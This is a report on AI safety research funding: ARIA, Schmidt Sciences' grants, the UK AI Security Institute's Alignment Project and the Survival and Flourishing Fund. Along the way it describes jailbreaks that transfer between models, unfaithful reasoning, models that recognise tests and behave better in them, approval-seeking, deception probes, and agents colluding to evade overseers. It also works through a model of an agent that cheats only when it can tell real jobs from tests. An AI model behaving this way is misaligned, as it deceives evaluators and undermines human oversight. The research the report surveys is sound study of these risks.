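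These replies seem good enough for power grids and similar systems. Engineers already rely on imperfect models with safety margins, and a proof would at least show that the controller respects those margins in every case they thought of. Testing also depends on assumptions, since the tests have to resemble the real world. The replies are much weaker for general-purpose AI. Dalrymple proposed using powerful AI only inside narrow applications with proofs, but this required the agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time.

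Software is easier to model, because people designed the rules that programs follow. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verified software can still fail if its specification leaves something out. Ammann expects this to matter more as AI takes over writing the proofs, because people will then have to trust mostly in the specifications and assumptions.

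ARIA's cybersecurity projects should directly test whether proofs keep systems safe. According to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, the builders will work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team will attack each system they verify. If the red team gets in through something the specification didn't cover, the sceptics will have an example of a valid proof that failed to keep a system safe.

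## Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants

Schmidt Sciences gives academics money for separate projects, most of them about testing or understanding language models, whereas ARIA asked its researchers to build parts of one system. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences as a nonprofit in 2024. It has no AI products, but Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, which has them. He ran Google for a decade and later chaired its parent company, Alphabet. The foundation also gave to the AI Safety Fund and is a partner in the Alignment Project.

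AI safety is a small part of the Schmidts' funding. Their foundation also supports astronomers, climate scientists and biologists, and runs a broader AI programme called AI2050. Eric Schmidt conceived the programme and co-chairs it with James Manyika, according to Schmidt Sciences (2024). AI2050 awards fellowships to individuals rather than grants for safety projects. In November 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced 28 fellows who could receive more than $18 million in total, an average of about $640,000 each. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that the 2026 group also has 28 fellows. Some fellows work on safer models, while others build AI systems that do science or apply AI to medicine.

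Schmidt Sciences makes its safety grants through a programme that began as AI Safety Science and is now the Science of Trustworthy AI. This programme is separate from AI2050, though the two overlap a little. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, both well known for their AI safety work, as AI2050 fellows. But adding all of AI2050 to the foundation's safety giving would nearly triple the apparent total for 2025.

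### The first 27 projects

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced the first grants, which totaled $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000. By July, Schmidt Sciences (2025) was describing the total as "more than $10 million", so the average may be slightly higher. At a nonprofit where each researcher costs twice their salary, $370,000 would pay for a researcher earning $100,000 a year for less than two years. A university lab can probably do more with the same money, because the university usually pays much of the professor's salary and doctoral students cost less than professional researchers.

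Schmidt Sciences wanted to pay for a basic science of AI safety. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour are isolated, and that a remedy for one family of models often doesn't work reliably on another. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice learns something about that chatbot, but a science would explain which other models have the same weakness and whether next year's models are likely to have it.

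Schmidt Sciences thinks academics are well placed to do AI safety research and that the field underuses them. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Like Coefficient Giving, the foundation argues that companies' incentives favour better products over safety. It concludes that philanthropists should support researchers at universities and nonprofits.

The first group included Yoshua Bengio at the Quebec AI institute Mila, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. Bengio has warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while Narayanan is known for criticising exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Schmidt Sciences probably wasn't trying to promote one view of AI risk, since it picked both.

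Grantees also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety and free access to OpenAI's models. This access creates a mild conflict of interest, since researchers who rely on it have a reason not to annoy OpenAI. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board. But Schmidt Sciences provided the money, so the grantees depended on OpenAI less than the AI Safety Fund's grantees depended on its corporate donors.

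### Attacks, agents and access

Kolter is studying why attacks developed for one model often work on others, even those built by different companies. An attack here is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, research that Kolter worked on in 2023 showed how to get around the safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

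Companies rely partly on secrecy to protect their models, but secrecy helps much less if an attack that works on a freely downloadable model also works on one that a company keeps on its own servers. The right defence depends on why the attack works on both. If models share a weakness because they learned from similar text, every developer probably has the problem. If the cause is similar safety training, a company could protect itself by training its model differently.

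Two other projects are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which also has an AI Safety Fund grant. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes both projects. Daniel Kang is writing benchmarks that measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks.

An attack on a real network can take many steps. If an attack has ten independent steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. A fairly small improvement in each skill can therefore make an agent several times as likely to complete the attack, and evaluators who only test the skills separately could miss this.

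Li is building a virtual environment in which red-teaming programs automatically test models and agents. She also wants to know how much access to a model each kind of evaluation requires. A customer using an API normally sees only the model's answers. With fuller access, a researcher could look at the model's internal calculations or retrain it to see what abilities its safety training was hiding. Academics can do a lot with API credits if answers alone are enough for most evaluations, but otherwise companies will have to give outside evaluators fuller access or accept that they will miss things.

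The other titles range from software verification to groups of interacting agents. Two concern contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, inflating its score. Another is *A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models*. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that limit how often a system makes a certain error.

In a simple version, engineers have a program that scores each of a model's answers for danger. They collect 99 answers that people have judged harmful, rank them by score, and block any new answer that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest. A new harmful answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off and getting through. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works.

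But the 5% limit holds only if the new answer comes from the same sort of source as the old ones. If users invent a new way of asking for dangerous help, the harmful answers may look different, and then the limit no longer applies. ARIA's proofs also depend on their assumptions. The statistical version is easier to apply to a chatbot because it needs examples of harm rather than a formal definition.

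### Models that reason before they answer

A second group of grants dealt with inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question. Developers had found that models do better on hard problems if they first write out long chains of reasoning. *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference Time* (Gajarawala, 2025) announced the call on 18 March 2025 and offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants had until 30 April to submit an initial 500-word description. Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects under this heading, which would cost $10 million if every one received the maximum.

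Several of the projects study whether people can trust the reasoning that a model writes down. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. An overseer who reads faithful reasoning may notice a plan to cheat, but a model could instead give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. One project measures faithfulness by running and debugging code, presumably because a computer can check a model's account of what a program does. Another studies models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, so an overseer would have no written reasoning to check.

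Another project studies "Hawthorne effects", a term for people changing their behaviour because they know researchers are watching. A reasoning model may similarly recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. Its evaluators would then overestimate its safety, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

Reasoning models were a good choice of subject because they were new enough in early 2025 that nobody had a long head start, and because outsiders can study much of their behaviour from the text alone.

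### The 2026 call

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered much larger grants. Applicants to its Science of Trustworthy AI program could request up to $1 million in the first tier, or $1 million to $5 million or more in the second, for projects lasting one to three years. A single $5 million grant would equal half the total shared by the first 27 projects. The foundation said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the second tier. Applications were due by 17 May.

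Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), has three aims. The first is to characterise and forecast misalignment, which here mainly refers to models that behave well in training and then pursue something else when conditions change. One of its examples is a model that learns to seek users' approval instead of helping them. The two goals may look identical in training because people tend to approve of helpful answers, but they lead to different answers when a user wants to hear that a bad plan is good. The foundation wants researchers to find out why models learn the wrong goal and which early signs predict it.

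The second aim is to develop better measurements, along with interventions that change what a model learns and not just what it outputs. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. An honesty test made up of trivia questions may have little, since a model can fail it by not knowing the answers. A test has predictive validity if its results match how the model behaves in real use. The agenda also includes work on estimating the chance of rare failures that may never appear in a test. If a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

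The third aim covers overseeing systems that are better than people at a task, where a person can't judge whether an answer is right just by reading it. Researchers have proposed splitting a hard task into parts that people can check, or having two models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. According to the agenda, most of this work has been theoretical, but models are now good enough for researchers to test it in experiments. Schmidt Sciences was considering grouping these projects to speed them up. This aim also covers the risks of many AI systems interacting, such as agents learning to cooperate in evading their overseers.

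The call also shows that the foundation had become more demanding about benchmarks. Several of the first 27 projects were building new tests or tools for making them. By 2026 Schmidt Sciences was warning applicants that a benchmark proposal would struggle without a credible argument that the benchmark measured the right thing. This seems a sensible lesson, because a new test is easy for an academic lab to publish, but companies can't do much with it if nobody knows what a high score means.

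Schmidt Sciences was due to announce its decisions in summer 2026, but in August its programme page still showed only the 47 projects from the first two groups. The $20 million figure in circulation for the foundation's 2026 AI safety spending is an outside estimate. The call doesn't set a total budget, and the founders' staff say Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* doesn't cover everything they support. Four grants of $5 million would total $20 million, so the estimate is plausible, but it isn't a commitment. It is also easy to confuse with the "up to $20 million" that Schmidt Sciences gave in July 2025 as the plan for the whole Alignment Project coalition.

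### The interpretability pilot

A separate pilot programme pays for interpretability research on deception. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, with a deadline of 26 May 2026 and decisions due that summer. Good results could lead to a much larger investment.

The foundation defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between a model's statements or actions and what it internally represents as true or best. It wants tools that detect this contradiction and others that steer the model back towards the truth. A common detection tool is the probe, a small program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers record that activity while the model makes true and false statements, train the probe to distinguish the two, and test it on new statements.

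Applicants have to show that their tools beat methods that don't look inside the model. This is a good requirement because interpretability research would add nothing practical if an overseer could catch the same lies by asking a few follow-up questions. The foundation will also fund negative results that show where ordinary training works better than steering. It excludes interpretability research that has no clear use against deception.

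Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. In most experiments, researchers know which lie they are looking for and can adjust a tool until it finds that lie. A blinded competition makes this much harder. The call for proposals asks for ordinary research projects, so the competition may be separate from the grants.

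Schmidt Sciences also manages a joint call for research proposals on groups of AI agents that work for different people or companies. The other partners are ARIA, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* requires applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. This requirement is especially useful when one of the partners is an AI company.

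| Programme | Size of each grant | Length | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | about $370,000 on average | not announced | not announced | 27 projects |
| Inference-time compute | up to $500,000 | 12–18 months | 30 April 2025 | 20 projects |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | 1–3 years | 17 May 2026 | Decisions due summer 2026 |
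| Interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1 million | 1–3 years | 26 May 2026 | Decisions due summer 2026 |
| Joint multi-agent call | up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1–2 years | 8 August 2026 | Decisions due autumn 2026 |

### What universities add

The best argument for funding universities is that it brings new people into AI safety. Schmidt Sciences lists about 60 people under the programme. Some, such as Bengio, Owain Evans and David Krueger, were already prominent in the field. Others are known for work in other fields, including Sergey Levine in robotics and Thomas Costello in psychology. Professors who take up a subject also bring students, who may keep working on it after the grant ends.

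Some of these professors could have raised the money from someone else, so not all 47 projects depended on the grants. Bengio, for example, has little trouble attracting donors. The foundation probably made more difference by funding less famous researchers, for whom $370,000 could determine what a lab works on for two years.

Academics also have to convince people outside the field. Schmidt Sciences uses both external reviewers and its own staff to choose projects, and researchers then normally submit their papers to journals or conferences, where other experts review them. Peer review is slow and misses many mistakes. But an academic lab's reputation depends on publishing, so a company would find it hard to suppress an awkward result.

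The grants' obvious weakness is speed, though the delays come more from universities than from the foundation. Universities have to hire students and postdoctoral researchers, often on an academic calendar. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on the May 2026 proposals by the end of the summer, whereas applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited ten months. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that checking the charitable status of recipients outside the United States can take up to 90 days.

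Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. This lets the foundation stop funding a failing project, but makes it harder for a lab to offer someone a three-year job. The foundation will pay several years in advance if a university requires it. It is less flexible about indirect costs such as buildings and administration, which it limits to 10%, far less than American research universities usually ask government funders to pay. The limit means more of the grant reaches the researchers, but some universities may be reluctant to host a project that doesn't cover its costs.

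A professor may also have a dozen other projects. Schmidt Sciences seems aware of this, since it gives priority in its larger tier to proposals that are a main focus for the lead researcher. A nonprofit with ten full-time staff can still set aside other work to study a model released the week before, which a university lab would find difficult.

These delays harm basic research less than they harm benchmarks. Kolter's question about why attacks transfer will probably still be worth answering when today's models are obsolete, but a benchmark that takes 18 months to build may be too easy for the models available when it is finished. One of the programme's stated goals is research that resists becoming obsolete, and by that standard the 2026 agenda looks better than the first group of projects, which included many benchmarks.

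Access to models is a harder problem, which money only partly solves. Schmidt Sciences offers computing, help from software engineers and API credits from several AI companies, but none of these lets an academic look inside a company's best model or test it before release. This limit matters most for the interpretability pilot, because using a probe requires access to the model's internal activity. Unless a company grants special access, the researchers will have to use models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Probes that work on those models may not work on the more capable ones that companies keep private.

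The foundation's rules also leave out some people who could do the work. In the joint call, a for-profit company can take part but can't lead a project, and an independent researcher needs a nonprofit to manage the money. By contrast, the AI Safety Fund could pay companies such as Nemesys Insights and Faculty AI directly.

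## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models for the British government. It launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The project combines money from governments, AI companies and philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, so it can judge research proposals itself.

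The project covers both how to build AI systems that don't try to do dangerous things and how to stop systems that do try. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute says it deliberately chose research areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. It also wanted to attract newcomers. The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the questions by academic discipline so that an economist or a statistician can find the part they might be able to help with.

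### Where the £27 million came from

The project started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 it gained another £12 million and several partners, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new total of £27 million is about $36 million, a little under a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety research in 2025. But some of the funded projects last two years, so the annual amount is smaller.

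Most of the partners have not published what they gave:

| Partner | Type | Published amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | State | None | Cash grants and staff time |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | State | Up to $1 million | Cash for Canadian researchers |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | State | None | Not stated |
| UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | State | None | Not stated |
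| OpenAI | Company | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Cash |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | Up to £5 million | Computing credits |
| Anthropic | Company | None | Includes computing |
| Microsoft | Company | None | Described only as "funding" |
| Schmidt Sciences; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropy | None | Not stated |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropy | None | Helps administer OpenAI's grant |
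| Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures | Investors and other backers | None | Probably includes venture investment |

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the February increase, but the source of the other £6.4 million is unexplained. Microsoft, Australia or another new partner may have provided it, or an earlier partner may have given more. The British government's share is also unpublished, which is odd for a programme it leads.

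Amazon's computing credits are probably separate from the original £15 million. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes them as an addition to the fund, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the £15 million as money to be distributed to successful proposals. Neither statement is quite conclusive, and the institute hasn't said whether the £27 million includes credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic would also provide computing.

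A company may receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business, whereas a university or nonprofit gives up nothing for a grant. Investors would expect to profit from the stake, so counting their investments as donations would overstate how much they had given away. The institute has not published how much venture capital its partners offered or whether any of the first winners received it.

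The project is only partly a pooled fund, because Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research. The Government of Canada (2025) announced $1 million for the British project, presumably in Canadian dollars. The money goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that the Canadian government helps to fund. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four projects will each receive $165,000 for one year and may get a second. The first year costs $660,000, and a second year for all four would bring the total to $1.32 million, so Canada will have to add money or turn down some extensions.

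Other funders can also issue grant agreements with their own terms. The partners share an application form and selection process, but each can keep some control over its money. This makes it easier for governments to join, since ministers can tell voters that the money was spent in their own country. It also means that researchers in countries without a contributing government can't compete for all of the £27 million.

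### How the institute chose

The UK AI Security Institute gave applicants six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short proposal. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. The institute planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so if it kept to that timetable, it reviewed an average of more than 100 a day.

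Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable" (likely to produce something people could use), and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet all five criteria. The criteria for innovation and the team's ability were in tension, because the institute wanted newcomers with original ideas but warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of research experience in the field.

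The 101 shortlisted applicants each got a "research sponsor", an institute researcher who spent about four weeks helping them improve the proposal, its methods and its budget. Neither the AI Safety Fund nor Schmidt Sciences has announced comparable help for applicants. It matters most for people such as economists, who may have a useful technique but not know which problems in AI safety are still open. It also risks pushing proposals toward what the institute's staff already believe.

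The sponsors had an incentive to favour proposals they had worked on, so the UK AI Security Institute kept them off the final panel. Expert reviewers assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. According to the institute's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", which matters when some funders are AI companies.

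The institute was due to notify winners by 19 November, ten weeks after the deadline. It publicly announced the 60 awards in February, about five months after the deadline. The AI Safety Fund's second round took twice as long, with a tenth as many applications.

The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. A university can cover wages while it waits, but a new nonprofit with no savings may struggle. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. Recipients also generally have a monthly call with their research sponsor. PhD students usually can't lead a project because the lead applicant needs an employment contract. Independent researchers can apply, and the institute may find an organisation to manage their grant.

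### The odds and the average award

The Alignment Project made 60 awards from more than 800 applications, a success rate of just under 7.5%. About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those received funding. The AI Safety Fund's open call had a slightly higher success rate of roughly 10%.

Dividing £27 million by 60 awards gives an average of £450,000, which in dollars is close to the AI Safety Fund's second-round average. This figure is probably too high. The average cash award falls to about £367,000 if the £27 million includes £5 million of computing credits, and falls further if some of the total was venture investment or went unspent. The four Canadian awards are much smaller, at $165,000 for the first year. The institute advertised grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and a few awards near the top of that range could raise the average well above the typical award.

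Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at £450,000 each would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the project had. That gap may overstate the missed opportunity, since the reviewers might have rejected some of the 41 unfunded proposals even with more money. But all 41 had passed a stage that eliminated seven in eight applicants, so another funder looking for technical projects could reasonably ask the institute for the list.

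Applicants came from 42 countries, but the winners work in only eight, according to the institute's parent department in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The emphasis on past research probably helped applicants from rich universities. It is hard to say more without knowing how many people applied from each country.

### What the winners study

The institute describes the 60 projects as covering mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Eleven of the projects give a sense of the range:

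| Field | Researchers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Incentives and information for AI systems |
| Economics | Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Trust and misalignment when people work with AI |
| Game theory | Zhijing Jin | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Statistics | John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Benjamin Van Roy | Data that reflect people's honest preferences |
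| Statistics | Linglong Kong | Whether further training can correct a misaligned model |
| Statistics | Bei Jiang | The probability of very rare failures |
| Mathematical modelling | Benjamin Van Roy | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system |
| Physics | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | More predictable training |
| Physics | Yonatan Kahn | Simulated particle-physics data for studying how models learn |
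| Computer science | LawZero | Scientist AI |
| Computer science | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models know that someone is testing them |

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Van Roy's two projects, and the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces the award to Smolin, who works at the school. These 11 projects aren't a random sample, because the institute picked three of them to illustrate the variety of its awards and four are the Canadian projects. But they suggest that the institute got the newcomers it wanted, since only two of the 11 come mainly from computer science. Only Kahn's has "benchmark" in its title, and his benchmark consists of simulated data for testing theories of how AI learns, whereas several of the first Schmidt Sciences grants paid for tests of finished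 models.

Some of the work overlaps with other funders' grants. Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping are studying much the same problem as the "Hawthorne effects" project that Schmidt Sciences funded. This overlap isn't necessarily wasteful, because models keep changing and a result that only one lab has found may not hold up. The ELLIS Institute (2026), where the three work, says the British grant will pay five researchers full-time for two years. If the award was within the usual £1 million limit, that is at most £100,000 per researcher per year.

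Jiang's project addresses failures too rare for ordinary tests to find, a problem also included in the Schmidt Sciences agenda. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where she and Kong work, she will use statistical tools that researchers in other fields already use for rare events. One standard tool, which she may or may not choose, splits a rare event into more common steps. Suppose a model leaks a dangerous recipe only if it first misreads a request, then ignores a warning, and then fails to stop itself. If the first step happens in one of every 100 conversations, and each later step follows the previous one once in every 100 times, the whole failure happens once in a million conversations. Watching for it directly would take several million conversations. Estimating each step separately might take a few thousand, if the researchers can start new conversations from the point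 where the previous step went wrong. The method fails if models can reach the same failure by another route that nobody thought of.

### Scientist AI

LawZero is a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Its Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Most AI companies are building agents, and an agent with the wrong goal may have reason to deceive the people who could stop it. A system that only answers questions about what is true should have less reason to lie.

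Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people have written. People write falsehoods and flatter, threaten and manipulate each other, so a model that imitates their text can learn to do the same. LawZero's answer is contextualization, its term for tracking where a statement came from and how far to trust it. For example, a web page claiming that a vaccine contains microchips is good evidence that someone wrote the claim but almost no evidence that it is true, so a model can learn something accurate from the page by learning only that someone wrote the claim.

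The project's other main idea is to divide the reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, since a checker with its own aims might approve a false hypothesis that served those aims.

The design is attractive, but both halves could go wrong. Readable reasoning helps only if it is faithful, in the sense some of Schmidt Sciences' grantees are studying. Two components that train together might also start using ordinary words in ways people don't understand. Even if Scientist AI works, companies may prefer agents because customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that describes it. LawZero's approach would then be most useful as a check on companies' agents, estimating the chance that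 a proposed action causes harm before the agent takes it.

### Economics for AI systems

Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and Stephen Morris, an economist at MIT, work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that people acting in their own interest produce a good result. A standard example is a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth £100 to you, bidding £90 doesn't lower the price you pay if you win, and it may lose you the painting. Bidding £110 changes the result only if the highest other bid is between £100 and £110, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. Bidders therefore do best by bidding what the painting is worth to them, so the seller doesn't have to rely on their honesty.

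Developers who can't be sure that an AI system shares their aims would like rules under which it behaves well anyway. The project studies how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. It also studies information design, or how behaviour depends on what each participant knows.

AI systems offer economists something new here, because developers can make them forget. Bergemann and Morris's group calls this memory design. A simple example, which isn't theirs, shows why it might matter. Suppose an agent does many jobs, and a fraction p of them are secretly tests. By cheating, the agent gains 1 on a real job but loses 10 on a test, because its developers catch it and retrain it. Its expected gain from cheating on a job is:

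(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

This is negative whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If one job in ten is a test, the agent does worse by cheating, as long as it can't distinguish tests from real jobs. An agent that remembers earlier jobs might notice that the tests all look alike, and could then behave perfectly in tests and cheat everywhere else. Erasing its memory after each job would prevent this, unless the agent could recognise a test just by reading it. The ELLIS group is studying this kind of test awareness.

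More fundamentally, language models may not resemble the participants in economic theory, who have stable preferences and respond sensibly to incentives. Current models can change their answers when someone rewords a question. The theory may fit better as companies train agents harder to achieve goals, and it would be useful to have it worked out by then. This is a reasonable bet for a funder with 60 grants to make, though it would be a poor one if there were only three.

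### Making training predictable

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the programs that adjust a model's weights during training. The adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on its training examples. Ordinary optimisers act roughly like a ball rolling with friction over a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. The ball rolls downhill, loses energy and comes to rest in a valley. A large model's landscape has a vast number of valleys, and nobody can predict which one the optimiser will end up in.

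Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, which in effect removes the friction. The ball's total energy stays the same, so it keeps moving instead of getting stuck. Physicists can calculate how often such a system visits each part of its landscape, so researchers can set up the method to spend most of its time where the loss is low, with known probabilities for where training will end.

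This matters for alignment because two models can do equally well in training for different reasons, like the helpful model and the approval-seeking one in the Schmidt Sciences agenda. If engineers knew that training was nine times as likely to produce the approval-seeking model, they could try to change the odds before spending millions on a training run. The project will test whether the method gives engineers this sort of control, and whether changing the attention blocks, the parts of a model that relate words to each other, makes the method faster.

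Knowing the probability of each set of weights doesn't let researchers tell which sets are aligned. Someone still has to recognise the approval-seeker, perhaps with the interpretability tools that Schmidt Sciences is paying for. The research could also improve AI models generally, since every developer wants a better optimiser. A similar objection applies to ARIA's proof tools, and the problem is probably unavoidable for anyone who studies how training works.

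### Company money and independent selection

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the project's £27 million. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute, so the total share from companies is higher. As with the AI Safety Fund, the worry is that companies will steer the money away from research that could embarrass them or slow them down.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its grant doesn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increases the number of already-vetted projects that the institute can fund in the current round. At the average award of £450,000, the grant would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

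The dates support this account. Business Today reports that OpenAI announced the grant on 19 February 2026, but the institute had planned to make its decisions by November. If the institute kept roughly to that plan, OpenAI was adding money to a list that reviewers had already drawn up. The two may have been talking for months before the announcement, but OpenAI would have been late to influence the shortlist.

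The published rules give weaker support. They allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI is promising not to do something the rules permit. The institute hasn't published which funder paid for which project, who sat on the final panel or the selection board, or whether any funder did its own scoring. Outsiders can confirm that the process had several stages and that the sponsors didn't make the final decisions, but they can't confirm that OpenAI kept its promise. There is no particular reason to doubt that it did.

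The publication policy is also weak. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the institute answered that restrictions would depend on the project and the source of the money, and told them to check with the funder before releasing results. This answer seems to concern investors more than donors, since a start-up may have trade secrets to protect. But the institute could easily have added a short rule that no donor may delay or block a paper.

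The UK AI Security Institute says its expert advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Some of them have potential conflicts of interest. Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant, and Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and nothing suggests that Bengio reviewed LawZero's proposal. The field is so small that any board of experts would probably have some conflicts. The usual solution is to publish which advisers stayed out of which decisions, but the institute hasn't done so.

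The awards are reassuring because a company that wanted to avoid awkward questions would probably not have chosen LawZero, which is building an alternative to the agents that OpenAI sells, or Van Roy, who wants to show mathematically how training could produce a catastrophic system. The institute is also much more independent than the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of AI company executives. It does depend on the companies for priority access to their best models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

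OpenAI also has a subtler influence through how it divides up the work. It argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing, and that outsiders are better at theory and unusual ideas. There is a lot of truth in this, but it leaves the companies to study their own best models, where an independent researcher would be most likely to find something unwelcome to them. The institute's emphasis on theory fits this division, though the institute chose its subjects months before OpenAI joined.

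### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government said a second round would open in the summer. In March the institute was still telling applicants on the project's website to expect it. By August the institute had changed the notice to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

The notice gives no reason for the decision. The simplest explanation is that the money ran out. In February the institute described the £27 million as "available", and by August it said over £27 million had been "awarded". OpenAI had given its money for the current round, so a second round would have needed new contributions. Changes in staff or priorities could also have contributed. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the launch, has a new organisation called Resolution, but the notice doesn't connect this to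 the decision.

Whatever the reason, the change hurts the people the project was trying to attract. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and resubmit their proposals. It gave individual feedback only to shortlisted applicants, so about 700 others got neither money nor feedback. An economist who spent the spring preparing a first proposal in AI safety may not prepare another. A funder that wants to bring people into a field needs to be predictable as well as generous, and a small annual round might have done more good here than one large one.

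The UK AI Security Institute also makes grants through other programmes. According to its *Grants*, it opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 that offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, including cyberattacks and attempts to get around models' safeguards. An earlier programme, described in the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million altogether. It funded work on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI, so only some of it counts as technical safety research. New academic grants of this size would be useful, but matching the Alignment Project would take well over 100 of them.

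It is too early to judge most of the research. A one-year Canadian project that began in February 2026 will finish in early 2027, and the ELLIS group's two-year project will run into 2028. Every recipient must send the institute a final report on its findings, which Alignment Project staff will compare with what the recipient promised. The institute hasn't said whether it will publish those reports.

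## The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on about a dozen outside evaluators each year, whereas the UK AI Security Institute could use its own researchers to judge proposals. An algorithm turns the evaluators' opinions into grants. The fund is an older funder that grew, having made its first grants in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

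Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders from an online grantmaking platform, takes these annual totals from the fund's homepage:

| Year | Total | Rounds announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $33 million | Two general rounds |
| 2024 | $41 million | One general round and one on AI hardware |
| 2025 | $35 million | One general round |
| 2026 | $64 million | One general round, with three smaller ones undecided in November |

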